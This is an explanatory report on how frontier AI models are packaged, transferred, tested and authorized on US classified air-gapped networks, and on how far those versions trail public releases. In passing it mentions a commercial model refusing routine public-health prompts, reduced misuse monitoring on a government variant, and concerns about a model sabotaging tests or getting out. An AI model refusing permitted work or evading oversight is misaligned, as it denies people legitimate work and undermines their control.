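# Model version lag and update control in air-gapped government deployments of frontier AI

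## Classified networks and the models that run on them

US defence and intelligence agencies use commercial AI models on classified computer networks that have no connection to the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok run there, and Anthropic's Claude did until the autumn of 2026. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems on the market, and they are built on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and then produce text, code or actions on request. The company that built such a model can replace it overnight on the public internet but usually cannot reach it on a classified network. A new version has to come in by a controlled transfer and pass the government's own tests, so the version in use may be older than the public one, and people outside the company decide when it changes.

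### High side and low side

The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret (Deutsche Welle). Officials call classified networks the "high side" and unclassified ones the "low side". The Pentagon's main secret-level network is SIPRNet, and JWICS carries top secret material for the military and the intelligence agencies. People who work at both levels often have two computers on their desk.

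An air-gapped system has no network path to the internet, but it can belong to a classified ("high-side") network. Thousands of users at bases around the world can share that network, and one model can serve all of them. But the model's developer can't send updates or receive error reports over the internet.

Agencies mostly reach these models through a classified cloud region, a group of data centres that a technology company runs only for government customers. Microsoft has one for secret work and another for top secret work, and Amazon and Google operate comparable isolated clouds. When Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its top secret cloud, a company executive described it as a private instance "isolated from the rest of the world", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers*. Products on classified networks are separate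 copies, so a model in Microsoft's public catalogue does not automatically appear in the top secret one.

The Pentagon also grades cloud services by "Impact Level". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that Level 5 is the highest grade for unclassified work. It covers sensitive material that the government doesn't classify but still keeps from the public. Level 6 covers secret data. Officials use the term "Level 7" for top secret systems, though Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it semi-official.

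The line between Levels 5 and 6 matters when reading the news because much of the coverage of "military ChatGPT" concerns the low side. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal for its whole workforce, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). They were cleared only to Level 5, so their launch there is not evidence of what runs on a secret or top secret network.

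### The parts of a deployed model

The system that users think of as "the model" has several components. The weights are billions or more of numbers, set by training and stored in large files, that determine how the model responds. Serving software loads those files onto processors, runs the arithmetic and returns the answers. The system prompt is plain text that the application's operator places before each user's request, with instructions about the task, the tone or the tools available. A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores prompts or answers for signs of misuse and in some installations blocks them.

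Serving software, system prompts and classifiers can all change while the model's weights stay the same. An engineer can close a security hole in the serving software, and an administrator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, with the new text applying from the next request. A classifier has its own weights, so improving it means installing another small model or changing the score at which it raises an alarm. Replacing the main weights can require changes to other components, because the old serving software may not load a model with a new internal design, and a system prompt tuned to one version can work badly with the next.

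Anthropic uses very different safeguards for commercial Claude and for Claude Gov, its variant for national security users. Commercial Claude's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores, according to the undisputed facts set out by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The order contains nothing on who writes the system prompts or maintains the serving software on the Pentagon's networks.

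Government variants exist largely because commercial models refuse some requests that are routine in government work. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a request Biddle uncovered through a freedom-of-information lawsuit (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A developer can reduce refusals by training different weights, changing the prompt and classifiers, or both, so two products with similar names may differ in more than their release dates.

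Classified documents are normally kept outside the model itself. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. If an analyst asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf, the software first searches a private library that holds only documents the analyst is cleared to read. It then passes the relevant passages and the question to the language model, which composes an answer from them. Many such systems erase the exchange when the session ends. With this method, a model whose training stopped a year ago can still answer correctly about last week, provided that somebody keeps the library current. Updating the library does not fix the model's faults or improve its skill at reasoning, coding or following instructions.

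### Why the weights stay fixed

Only training changes a language model's weights. When someone uses the model, the serving software combines the weights with the text of the request and calculates the reply piece by piece, but writes nothing back to the weight files. Most systems add some randomness to this calculation, so the same question can get different answers. A chatbot that seems to remember the start of a conversation is receiving the earlier messages again with each new request.

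The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot "degrade or change on [its] own". The evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the point. The government had good reason to contest it, having argued that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, but it offered no rebuttal. Any model that runs from fixed weight files is static in the same sense. However, a new system prompt or an outdated document library can still make its answers noticeably better or worse, even though the weights haven't changed.

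Conventional software consists of functions that people wrote separately, so a programmer can find the faulty lines and ship a small replacement file. A behaviour in a neural network rarely sits in one identifiable place, so the developer corrects it with more training, which can change weights throughout the model and alter answers unrelated to the original fault. According to the court record, developers cannot update Claude like conventional software and must train a new model to replace the old one completely.

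Developers often start from existing weights when they update a model, and they can package the change as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the serving software loads beside the originals. An adapter is much quicker to move across an air gap than a full model. It saves less time on testing, because it can affect any answer the model gives.

The air gap only stops traffic to and from the outside, so it does not itself freeze the weights either. An agency with the weights, enough processors and the right software could train a model entirely within the classified network, although Nextgov/FCW gave isolation as the reason users of GPT-4 on the top secret cloud could not train it on new data. German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training on secret data. The strongest objection to such training is that a model trained on classified reports might repeat them to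 users not cleared to read them, whereas a document library can check each user's permissions first.

### The commercial baseline and the four parties

In an ordinary commercial deployment, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can move everyone to a new version, quickly rewrite its own system prompt, or tighten a classifier when a new kind of attack appears. It can also monitor traffic for misuse, within the limits of its contracts and privacy terms. Business customers can often stay on a particular dated version until the developer retires it. If a version proves dangerous, the developer can withdraw it within hours because it controls the machines that handle every request. Customers can cut off a connected service just as fast. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products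 on 27 February 2026, the government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, while the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove it. The air gap explains only part of that difference. The Pentagon had also built Claude into other software, and Scientific American reported that staff would have to remove each integration piece by piece.

On the high side, four parties share the work that one company does for a public chatbot:

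- The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and supplies the weights.
- The cloud operator, such as Microsoft or Amazon, runs the classified data centres that host the model.
- The integrator, such as the defence software company Palantir, builds the model into the programs that analysts and commanders actually use.
- The agency supplies the users and the data, evaluates the model, and has one of its officials sign the authorization to operate, a written acceptance of the risk of running a system on a government network.

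Claude reached Pentagon users through a chain of three companies. According to German, Anthropic made a deal in 2024 with Palantir, which provided the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which provided the cloud. Pentagon users used Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for sorting and analysing military data. For Gemini, the chain can be shorter because Google both develops the model and runs a cloud.

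### Frontier models on US classified networks since 2024

Microsoft announced GPT-4 for its top secret cloud in May 2024, after about 18 months of work. Defence officials still had to approve it before anyone could use it on a live classified system. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude the same year, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov since March 2025.

Accounts differ on which company was first on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic was "the first company on the high-side". Microsoft's announcement seems to contradict this, but the two probably refer to different events, since a cloud operator can offer a model long before an agency uses it. Most of the dates in this history require the same caution because they could refer to either event.

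In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). None of these contracts by itself put a model on a classified network. The next firm date is 15 January 2026, when Microsoft confirmed in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was available in both of its air-gapped clouds.

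The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. A district court ruled against the government in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a designation in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic tools then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

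On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements covering Impact Levels 6 and 7 with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements won't necessarily provide eight models, since Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the group as a mix of open-source developers, proprietary ones and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight had not finished their contracts. The Pentagon did not say when any model would be available. OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already in military use somewhere in the department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

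Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT, and Grok, which they found much faster. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether, according to the Korean-language article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Anthropic's models may still have been in use on some classified networks. In the spring, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was using the company's Mythos model, but they did not establish on which network.

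For the end of 2026, the public evidence of use on classified networks is strongest for OpenAI's models and Grok, because Michael placed both in Maven while discussing the classified migration. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon also uses Google's models and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron, but Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, does not report which networks he meant. The reported remarks from Michael and Sankar include no version numbers.

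## How a new model version reaches a classified network

The public record has no complete account of how any one model version got from its developer to analysts. But court evidence describes how the Pentagon tests Claude, Google publishes an upgrade manual for one of its air-gapped products, and a journalist has described how OpenAI's weights arrived at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The government's general security rules cover much of the rest. The steps have a natural order, since a model must reach a network before anyone can test it there, but agencies can overlap some steps and may have to repeat any that fail.

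### Preparing a version for government use

The developer first decides whether to supply a new public model's commercial weights unchanged or train a variant for national security work. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Gov, which it designed specifically to handle classified information, according to a company statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The extra training takes time, and because it changes the weights, the developer has to repeat its own safety and quality tests on the result.

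The contract can also affect which version the government gets. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced a deal to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), the deal covered o1 or another of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That wording allowed a newer model, and the laboratory ended up with o3. If the contract had named only o1, the parties would have had to amend it or install the older model.

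A company new to classified work must wait much longer before this process can begin. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That clearance belongs to the company, so Anthropic did not need a new one for each version of Claude.

### Packaging, signing and scanning

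The weights can't run on their own, so the package also needs serving software, the drivers that let this software use the processors, configuration files, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. If a small component is missing, an installer on an internet-connected computer downloads it, but on a classified network the installation stops and someone has to bring the missing file through the whole transfer process. The packager can avoid this by testing the installation first on a disconnected machine set up like the one on the classified network.

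Next, the packager computes a hash for each file. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. The receiving side computes the hash again and compares the two. A match shows that the copy is intact but not who made the file, because an attacker who replaced the weights could also replace the hash.

A digital signature solves that problem. The developer uses a private key to sign the hash, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. But the receiver needs an authentic copy of the public key. If the key arrives on the same drive as the weights, an attacker who controls the drive can replace both.

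Security staff then scan the package for malware. Scanners work reasonably well on the serving software, where they can look for known malicious code and components with published flaws. Serving software typically uses many open-source components, and researchers may discover a flaw in one of them after the packager has finished. The security team must then either accept the flaw for now or wait for a new package.

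Weights are harder to inspect because, to a scanner, a file of trained numbers looks much like random data. The file format also matters, because many older models use pickle, a Python format that can run hidden commands when a program opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and their labels. A scanner can confirm that a file follows this format, but only tests of the model's behaviour can show whether the model itself is bad.

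Encryption complicates the scan. The developer wants to encrypt the weights in transit because anyone who steals unencrypted weights can run the model, but a scanner can't inspect the contents of an encrypted file. The developer and the agency therefore have to agree on a secure place to decrypt the weights before the scan, or the agency has to accept a file it hasn't inspected.

### Crossing the air gap

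The court found that Anthropic's role in putting a model on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor. Other organizations carry the model across the air gap, through a one-way device or on physical media.

The usual one-way device is a data diode. In the optical kind, the low side has a light transmitter, the high side has a receiver, and no fibre runs back, so secrets can't leak out through it. But ordinary file transfer relies on the receiver to request missing pieces, which it can't do through a diode. The sender therefore adds redundant data or sends the whole file more than once. If the hash still doesn't match, an operator on the high side has to ask the sender by some other means to try again.

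With physical media, staff copy the package to a drive, log it and carry it in. Security rules generally treat a drive as classified once it connects to a classified system, so it may never return to the low side.

The time a network transfer takes depends on the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the bytes used to store each one, and the speed of the link:

transfer time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

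One trillion parameters at one byte each make 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second they take 8,000 seconds to cross, about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second they take about 22 hours. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so it is worth trying other sizes:

| Model | Size of weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
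| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| 5 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |

These times assume that the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else. Sending every file twice doubles them, so the slowest case in the table would take nearly 19 days. An adapter one-hundredth the size of a 1-terabyte model would cross the faster link in 80 seconds.

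A courier takes as long to carry ten terabytes as one. Carrying ten terabytes on a six-hour trip averages 3.7 gigabits per second, faster than either link in the table. Staff must also copy the files on and off the drives, which adds nearly three hours at each end if the drives run at 1 gigabyte per second.

So the transfer should normally take between a few hours and a few days. It could account for a delay of several weeks only if the model were very large and the link very slow, and then the obvious solution would be to send a courier. Scheduling cleared staff at both ends and a slot on the one-way device could easily take longer than moving the data.

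### Google's upgrade procedure

Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, that customers can run with no outside connection. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* sets out the upgrade procedure for the smallest air-gapped version, a self-contained appliance. An administrator downloads the update to a laptop, checks its signature with Google's public key and copies the package to a USB drive. The administrator then plugs the drive into a machine inside the air-gapped environment, checks the signature again, unpacks the files and confirms that the version number is correct.

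Before starting the upgrade, the administrator must obtain seven access roles. A single command then checks that the upgrade machine and the storage are ready, loads the new files into the appliance's software library, and upgrades the appliance's management system, services, operating systems, network switch and storage. Each step must finish before the next one starts, so a fault in an early step delays all the later ones.

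The signature check can cause a delay. The appliance uses a root certificate to verify the keys that Google signs its releases with. Google Cloud's *Rotate package validation certificate* instructs administrators to replace this certificate when they see an instruction to do so in a release notice or in a warning during an upgrade. An administrator may therefore learn only partway through an upgrade that the certificate needs replacing.

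Customers of the full data-centre product likewise bring the software in on an external hard drive or thumb drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. They can check it with the hash function SHA256 or MD5. Researchers showed in 2004 that two different files can share an MD5 hash, so although MD5 still catches a damaged copy, it is weak protection against someone trying to deceive the receiver.

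Google's Gemini models can run on this product. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reported that they were generally available for the air-gapped configuration, with several Singapore government agencies among the early users. But Google's upgrade manual doesn't mention Gemini's weights, so they may arrive separately from the cloud software.

### OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos

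Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. The weights contained no government secrets at that point, so the guards were probably there to prevent the theft of a working copy of one of OpenAI's best models.

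First-hand sources confirm the installation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) reports that the company deployed reasoning models there for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Neither source describes how the weights were transported, so Keating's reporting is the only source for the detail about the briefcases.

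It's also unclear whether the briefcases crossed an air gap into a classified network. According to Keating, researchers first used Venado for a wide range of science, and it moved to the secure network in August. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated 8 May, says the move was already under way. Both could be right if the move took all summer. If Keating's sequence is right, OpenAI delivered the weights to an unclassified machine, and they entered the classified network when the laboratory moved the whole computer.

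Whichever account is right, the journey was a small part of the wait. The delivery came more than three months after the January agreement. The announcement that o3 was running on a classified network came about three months or slightly more after the delivery, although the laboratory may have started using it there earlier.

### Processors on the high side

A model also needs enough processors for their combined fast memory to hold all its weights. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. The original version of that chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory attached to its graphics processor, so a 1-terabyte model would need at least 11 of them for the weights alone. It would need more chips to hold the text of users' conversations and to run extra copies of the model if many people used it at once, but Venado has plenty of room for this.

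When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to the secure network, several scientific projects that had been using it lost access, Vox reported. This was one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

Commercial cloud operators have had to build capacity as well. Microsoft spent 18 months working on GPT-4 for its top secret cloud, and the work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. Before customers of Google's air-gapped product can install anything, Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling and draws up a design, and a supplier then ships the racks. Shirodkar (2025), the Google executive in charge of the product, announced that Gemini would run there on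 Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which customers have to buy. An agency that owned only older processors would need new ones before it could run its first Gemini model.

A classified region has a fixed number of processors until someone installs more inside a guarded building, whereas a public cloud operator can shift processors from other jobs when a new model launches. The limit is a particular problem during a changeover, because running the old and new versions side by side takes about twice as many processors as running one, if the two are similar in size. Without spare capacity, the operator has to take the old model away from some users before the new one is ready for them.

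Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't publish how many AI processors their classified regions contain, so outsiders can't tell how often a shortage delays a new version. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on computing for US government customers, including its secret and top secret regions, with construction to begin in 2026. The size of the investment suggests that Amazon expected demand to exceed its existing capacity. Still, a new version that is no larger than the old one and runs on the same chips can use the existing processors, so shortages should mostly affect first installations and large increases in model size.

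### Security testing and evaluation

The cloud operators and the Pentagon tested every new Claude model before anyone could use it in operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The tests consisted of security testing, which looks for ways the new software could expose the network or its data, and evaluation, which measures how well the model does the work.

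For the evaluation, testers gave Claude prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with baseline results from models and with people's responses. If an agency wants a model to summarize intercepted messages, its testers could give the same hundred messages to the old model, the new model and a few experienced analysts, then check which summaries left out something important. The new version might do better overall but worse at one task the agency cares about, and someone would then have to decide whether the improvement elsewhere is worth it.

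Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. It could only respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and it couldn't see the prompts the department gave Claude. This lack of access limits how quickly a developer can fix a fault. On the developer's public service, an engineer can often rerun the exact prompt that produced a bad answer. On a classified network, the prompt may be classified, so the engineer may have only a general description to work from. If the fault needs more training to fix, the developer has to produce new weights, which must go through packaging, transfer and testing again.

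The court's account relies on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. It does not include the tests' pass marks or results, or indicate how long they took. The government's own record also did not discuss whether such tests could detect deliberate sabotage, which became an important question in the litigation.

### Authorization

An official still has to accept the risk of running the model. For most Pentagon systems, the procedure has been the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed and the Pentagon adopted in 2014. The system's owner judges how much harm a breach would cause, selects security measures to match, and puts them in place. An assessor then checks whether they work. A senior official, the authorizing official, reads the assessment and grants an authorization to operate, grants it with conditions,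 or refuses it. Pentagon authorizations usually last up to three years, with monitoring in between. In September 2025 the department announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is supposed to rely more on automated and continuous checks.

Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, which dates from 2008, has a similar structure and draws on many of the same NIST standards. The directive also encourages agencies to accept one another's security assessments. If one agency has examined a model service, a second may be able to reuse much of that work, although its own official still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

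An authorization to operate covers a system, and the model is only one part of it. The classified cloud region has its own authorization, and an integrator's application running on it may have another. A new model version therefore raises the question of whether the existing authorization still holds.

NIST's guide to the framework, last revised in 2018, says that a "significant change" can trigger a new authorization decision. It defines this as a change likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new or upgraded operating system, application or hardware platform, and changes to how the system processes information, but these count only if they are likely to have such an effect.

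The guide's examples don't include model weights, so the authorizing official has to use judgment. A new system prompt would normally look like a routine configuration change. New weights that run on the same serving software are harder to classify, because the software and its connections stay the same but the system's behaviour may change. A new model that also needs different serving software or a new type of processor is much closer to NIST's examples. So is one that can run code or act on other systems when the old version could only write text, because that changes what the system can do with classified data.

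According to the court evidence on Claude, each new model needed approval before the Pentagon could use it operationally. This approval is separate from the authorization of the surrounding system and can be required even when the department does not reopen that authorization.

In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work, at Impact Levels 4 and 5. A secret network needs a separate authorization, though officials may be able to reuse some of the same evidence. An agency can also refuse authorization for reasons unrelated to testing. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump's order against Anthropic, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model because the order prohibited its use.

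A model can be installed on a classified network before it is approved. Manson reported that in 2024 Microsoft's GPT-4 service was already answering questions on the top secret cloud while the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

Testing and approval are therefore the steps most likely to be slow when an agency replaces one version with another of similar size. The processors are already in place, and the transfer takes a few days at most, except in extreme cases. For a first installation, building the computing capacity can take as long as testing and approval, or longer, as the work in Iowa suggests. The evidence is indirect, however, because neither the Pentagon nor the cloud operators have published when testing of a particular version began and ended.

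### Switching users over

After approval, the integrator has to connect the new version to the programs that analysts use. This can mean rewriting system prompts, checking that the model still returns answers in the format those programs require, and testing its links to document libraries and other tools. An integrator with enough processors can send a small share of requests to the new version first and keep the old one running in case something goes wrong.

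Los Alamos had trouble with this kind of work when it built Terrier, a chatbot that uses language models to search historical weapons documents. Its developers struggled with the classified network's restrictions and had to make sure that users had both the clearance and a work-related need to see each file. The chatbot can now search more than two million documents, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026).

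The final change may be a single setting that determines which model the application calls. Until the integrator changes it, analysts keep getting answers from the old version, even if the new one has been on the same network for weeks with every approval it needs.

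## How far classified versions trail public releases

Two measures describe how old a model on a classified network is. Release lag is the number of days between a version's public release and its availability on the network, so it is fixed once the version becomes available there. Version age is the time since the public release of the version in use, and it grows until someone installs a newer one.

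OpenAI released GPT-5.2 to the public on 11 December 2025, and Microsoft offered it in its two air-gapped clouds on 15 January 2026, a release lag of 35 days. If an agency was still using GPT-5.2 on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6, the model's version age was 210 days.

### Four dates that announcements blur

Release lag depends on what counts as availability. A version can have four different dates on a classified network:

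- It is installed when its weights are on the network and it can answer requests.
- It is authorized when an official accepts the risk of running it.
- It is available when agencies and integrators can select it for their work.
- It is in actual use when the programs that analysts work with send their requests to it.

Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in the top secret cloud by 7 May 2024. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) disclosed the authorization for Azure OpenAI, the service through which customers reach OpenAI's models, 254 days later, on 16 January 2025. By then the service offered a newer model, GPT-4o, which DefenseScoop reported that agencies could use for top secret work. Microsoft did not name any agency that was using it.

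Announcement dates can make the delay look longer than it was. The Pentagon authorized Azure OpenAI for secret data in early February 2025, but Microsoft announced the authorization about ten weeks later, on 16 April, according to Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*.

News reports sometimes describe a model as available before users have access to it. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (February 2026) described ChatGPT as joining Gemini and Grok on the Pentagon's unclassified portal, which implied that Grok was already there. At the time, the Pentagon had only signed an agreement with xAI, and users didn't get Grok until 31 August.

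### The dated record

Four versions have both a public release date and a published date on a US classified network:

| Version | Public release | Classified date | What the company or laboratory announced | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 7 May 2024 | Installed in the top secret cloud, accreditation still to come | 420 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 16 January 2025 | Authorized for top secret work | 248 |
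| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 28 August 2025 | Running on Los Alamos' classified network | 134 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Available in the secret and top secret clouds | 35 |

The classified dates are those of the announcements, so the events themselves may have come somewhat earlier.

The numbers fall with every row, but the rows measure different events, so this doesn't prove that deliveries are getting steadily faster. If the January 2025 authorization was the first to cover GPT-4 for top secret work, GPT-4 took 674 days to be authorized, not 420. GPT-5.2's 35 days count only the time until Microsoft made it available. An agency might have needed weeks or months more to test it and connect it to its software.

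GPT-4 was also a first installation, and Microsoft had started work on the service around November 2022, before the model was public. GPT-5.2 went into clouds where the service was already authorized. Customers there could also use Nvidia's H200 processors, as Phillips (2025) had announced six weeks earlier. GPT-5.2 also had priority, and Microsoft credited government customers with influencing "an accelerated release timeline", so a version that no customer was pressing for could easily have taken longer.

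Claude, Gemini and Grok are missing from the table. The Pentagon has had Claude Gov since March 2025, but the public record doesn't show which commercial version it corresponds to, so there is no release date to count from. Google sells an air-gapped product that can run Gemini, but there is no published date for any particular version on a US classified network. The best evidence for Grok is what Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September 2026 about the models in Maven. His remarks are evidence of actual use, whose date is the hardest of the four to find, but he didn't say when Maven's users got Grok or which version they had. There also appears to be no public date for any OpenAI version after GPT-5.2 on a classified network.

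All four rows are OpenAI models, and three of the rows come from Microsoft, which had a commercial interest. Companies have more reason to announce a fast delivery than a slow one. The table also omits versions that never reach the network, so an average of the published lags would leave out the worst cases.

Outsiders know about one slow delivery on the unclassified side only because OpenAI announced it in advance. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the deployment on 9 February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in "early July", according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It launched on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. A former defence official described the preparation as "arduous", with one agency building the environment while the National Security Agency (NSA) looked for ways that attackers could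 get in or the model could get out.

Secrecy can also hide fast deliveries. An intelligence agency that received a new model on the day of its release would probably not announce it. The table therefore can't give a typical lag, but it does show that a cloud operator can get a new version onto a top secret network in about five weeks, and that at least one version took more than a year.

### Why release lag understates the gap

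Even a reliable figure for release lag would understate the age of models on classified networks, because it measures a version's age only on the day it arrives. If a network gets a new model every U days and each model is L days old on arrival, the version's age rises from L just after an update to L + U just before the next one, and averages L + U/2.

The newest public model gets older between releases too. If the developer releases one every R days, its average age is R/2. Subtracting this from the network's average version age gives the average gap between the release dates of the two models:

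average gap = L + U/2 − R/2

With L = 35, U = 180 and R = 60, the gap is 35 + 90 − 30 = 95 days. So a network that updated about twice a year would trail public releases by more than three months on average, even if every model it received was five weeks old on arrival.

Sixty days is a reasonable value for R. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and GPT-5.6 followed 77 days later. Counting GPT-5.4, which came out earlier, OpenAI released at least three versions in the 210 days after GPT-5.2, an average of one every 70 days or less.

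The value of U is much harder to establish. Microsoft's three dates in the table are 254 and 364 days apart, but the company may have added other versions without announcing them. Trying several values is more useful than guessing one:

| Release lag (L) | Days between network updates (U) | Days between public releases (R) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| 35 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
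| 30 | 180 | 60 | 90 |
| 35 | 180 | 60 | 95 |
| 35 | 364 | 60 | 187 |

The gap between the classified and public versions equals the release lag only if the network installs every version. For a network that updates twice a year, cutting the release lag from 35 days to 30 shortens the average gap by five days, while updating four times a year shortens it by 45.

The formula assumes regular intervals. If a network's updates alternate between 60 and 300 days apart, the average interval is still 180 days, but five-sixths of the time falls in the long intervals. The average time since the last update is then 130 days instead of 90, and the gap grows from 95 days to 135. Irregular public releases shrink the gap, because they raise the average age of the newest public model.

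The lag also depends on which public models the comparison includes. GPT-5.5 came out a week after Anthropic's latest model, so a public user willing to switch companies gets a new model more often than every 60 days. Suppose three developers each release a model every 60 days, evenly spaced. The public then gets a new model every 20 days, and a network that updates a single developer's model twice a year trails the newest public model by 35 + 90 − 10 = 115 days. If the network carries all three developers' models and staggers their updates, it gets a new model every 60 days and trails by 55 days.

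Michael gave a similar reason for using several suppliers. The Pentagon had relied on one model on its classified networks, and he said troops would have been in a bad position if that model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". But the newest model isn't always the best, and each additional supplier means more versions to test.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a target for release lag in the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI programmes, to arrange with vendors for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

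The paragraph of Hegseth's memorandum that sets the 30-day target for deploying models doesn't mention classified networks. The target probably covers them, since it applies to "all echelons" and the memorandum also calls for models on GenAI.mil "at all classification levels". But Hegseth didn't define "deployed", so a vendor could meet the target by installing a model within 30 days even if analysts had to wait months to use it.

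The wording also allows two very different results. If the department must deploy every new model within 30 days, a network trails the public releases by an average of 30 days. If the target applies only to the models the department chooses to deploy, a network that updates twice a year can meet it every time and still trail by an average of 90 days.

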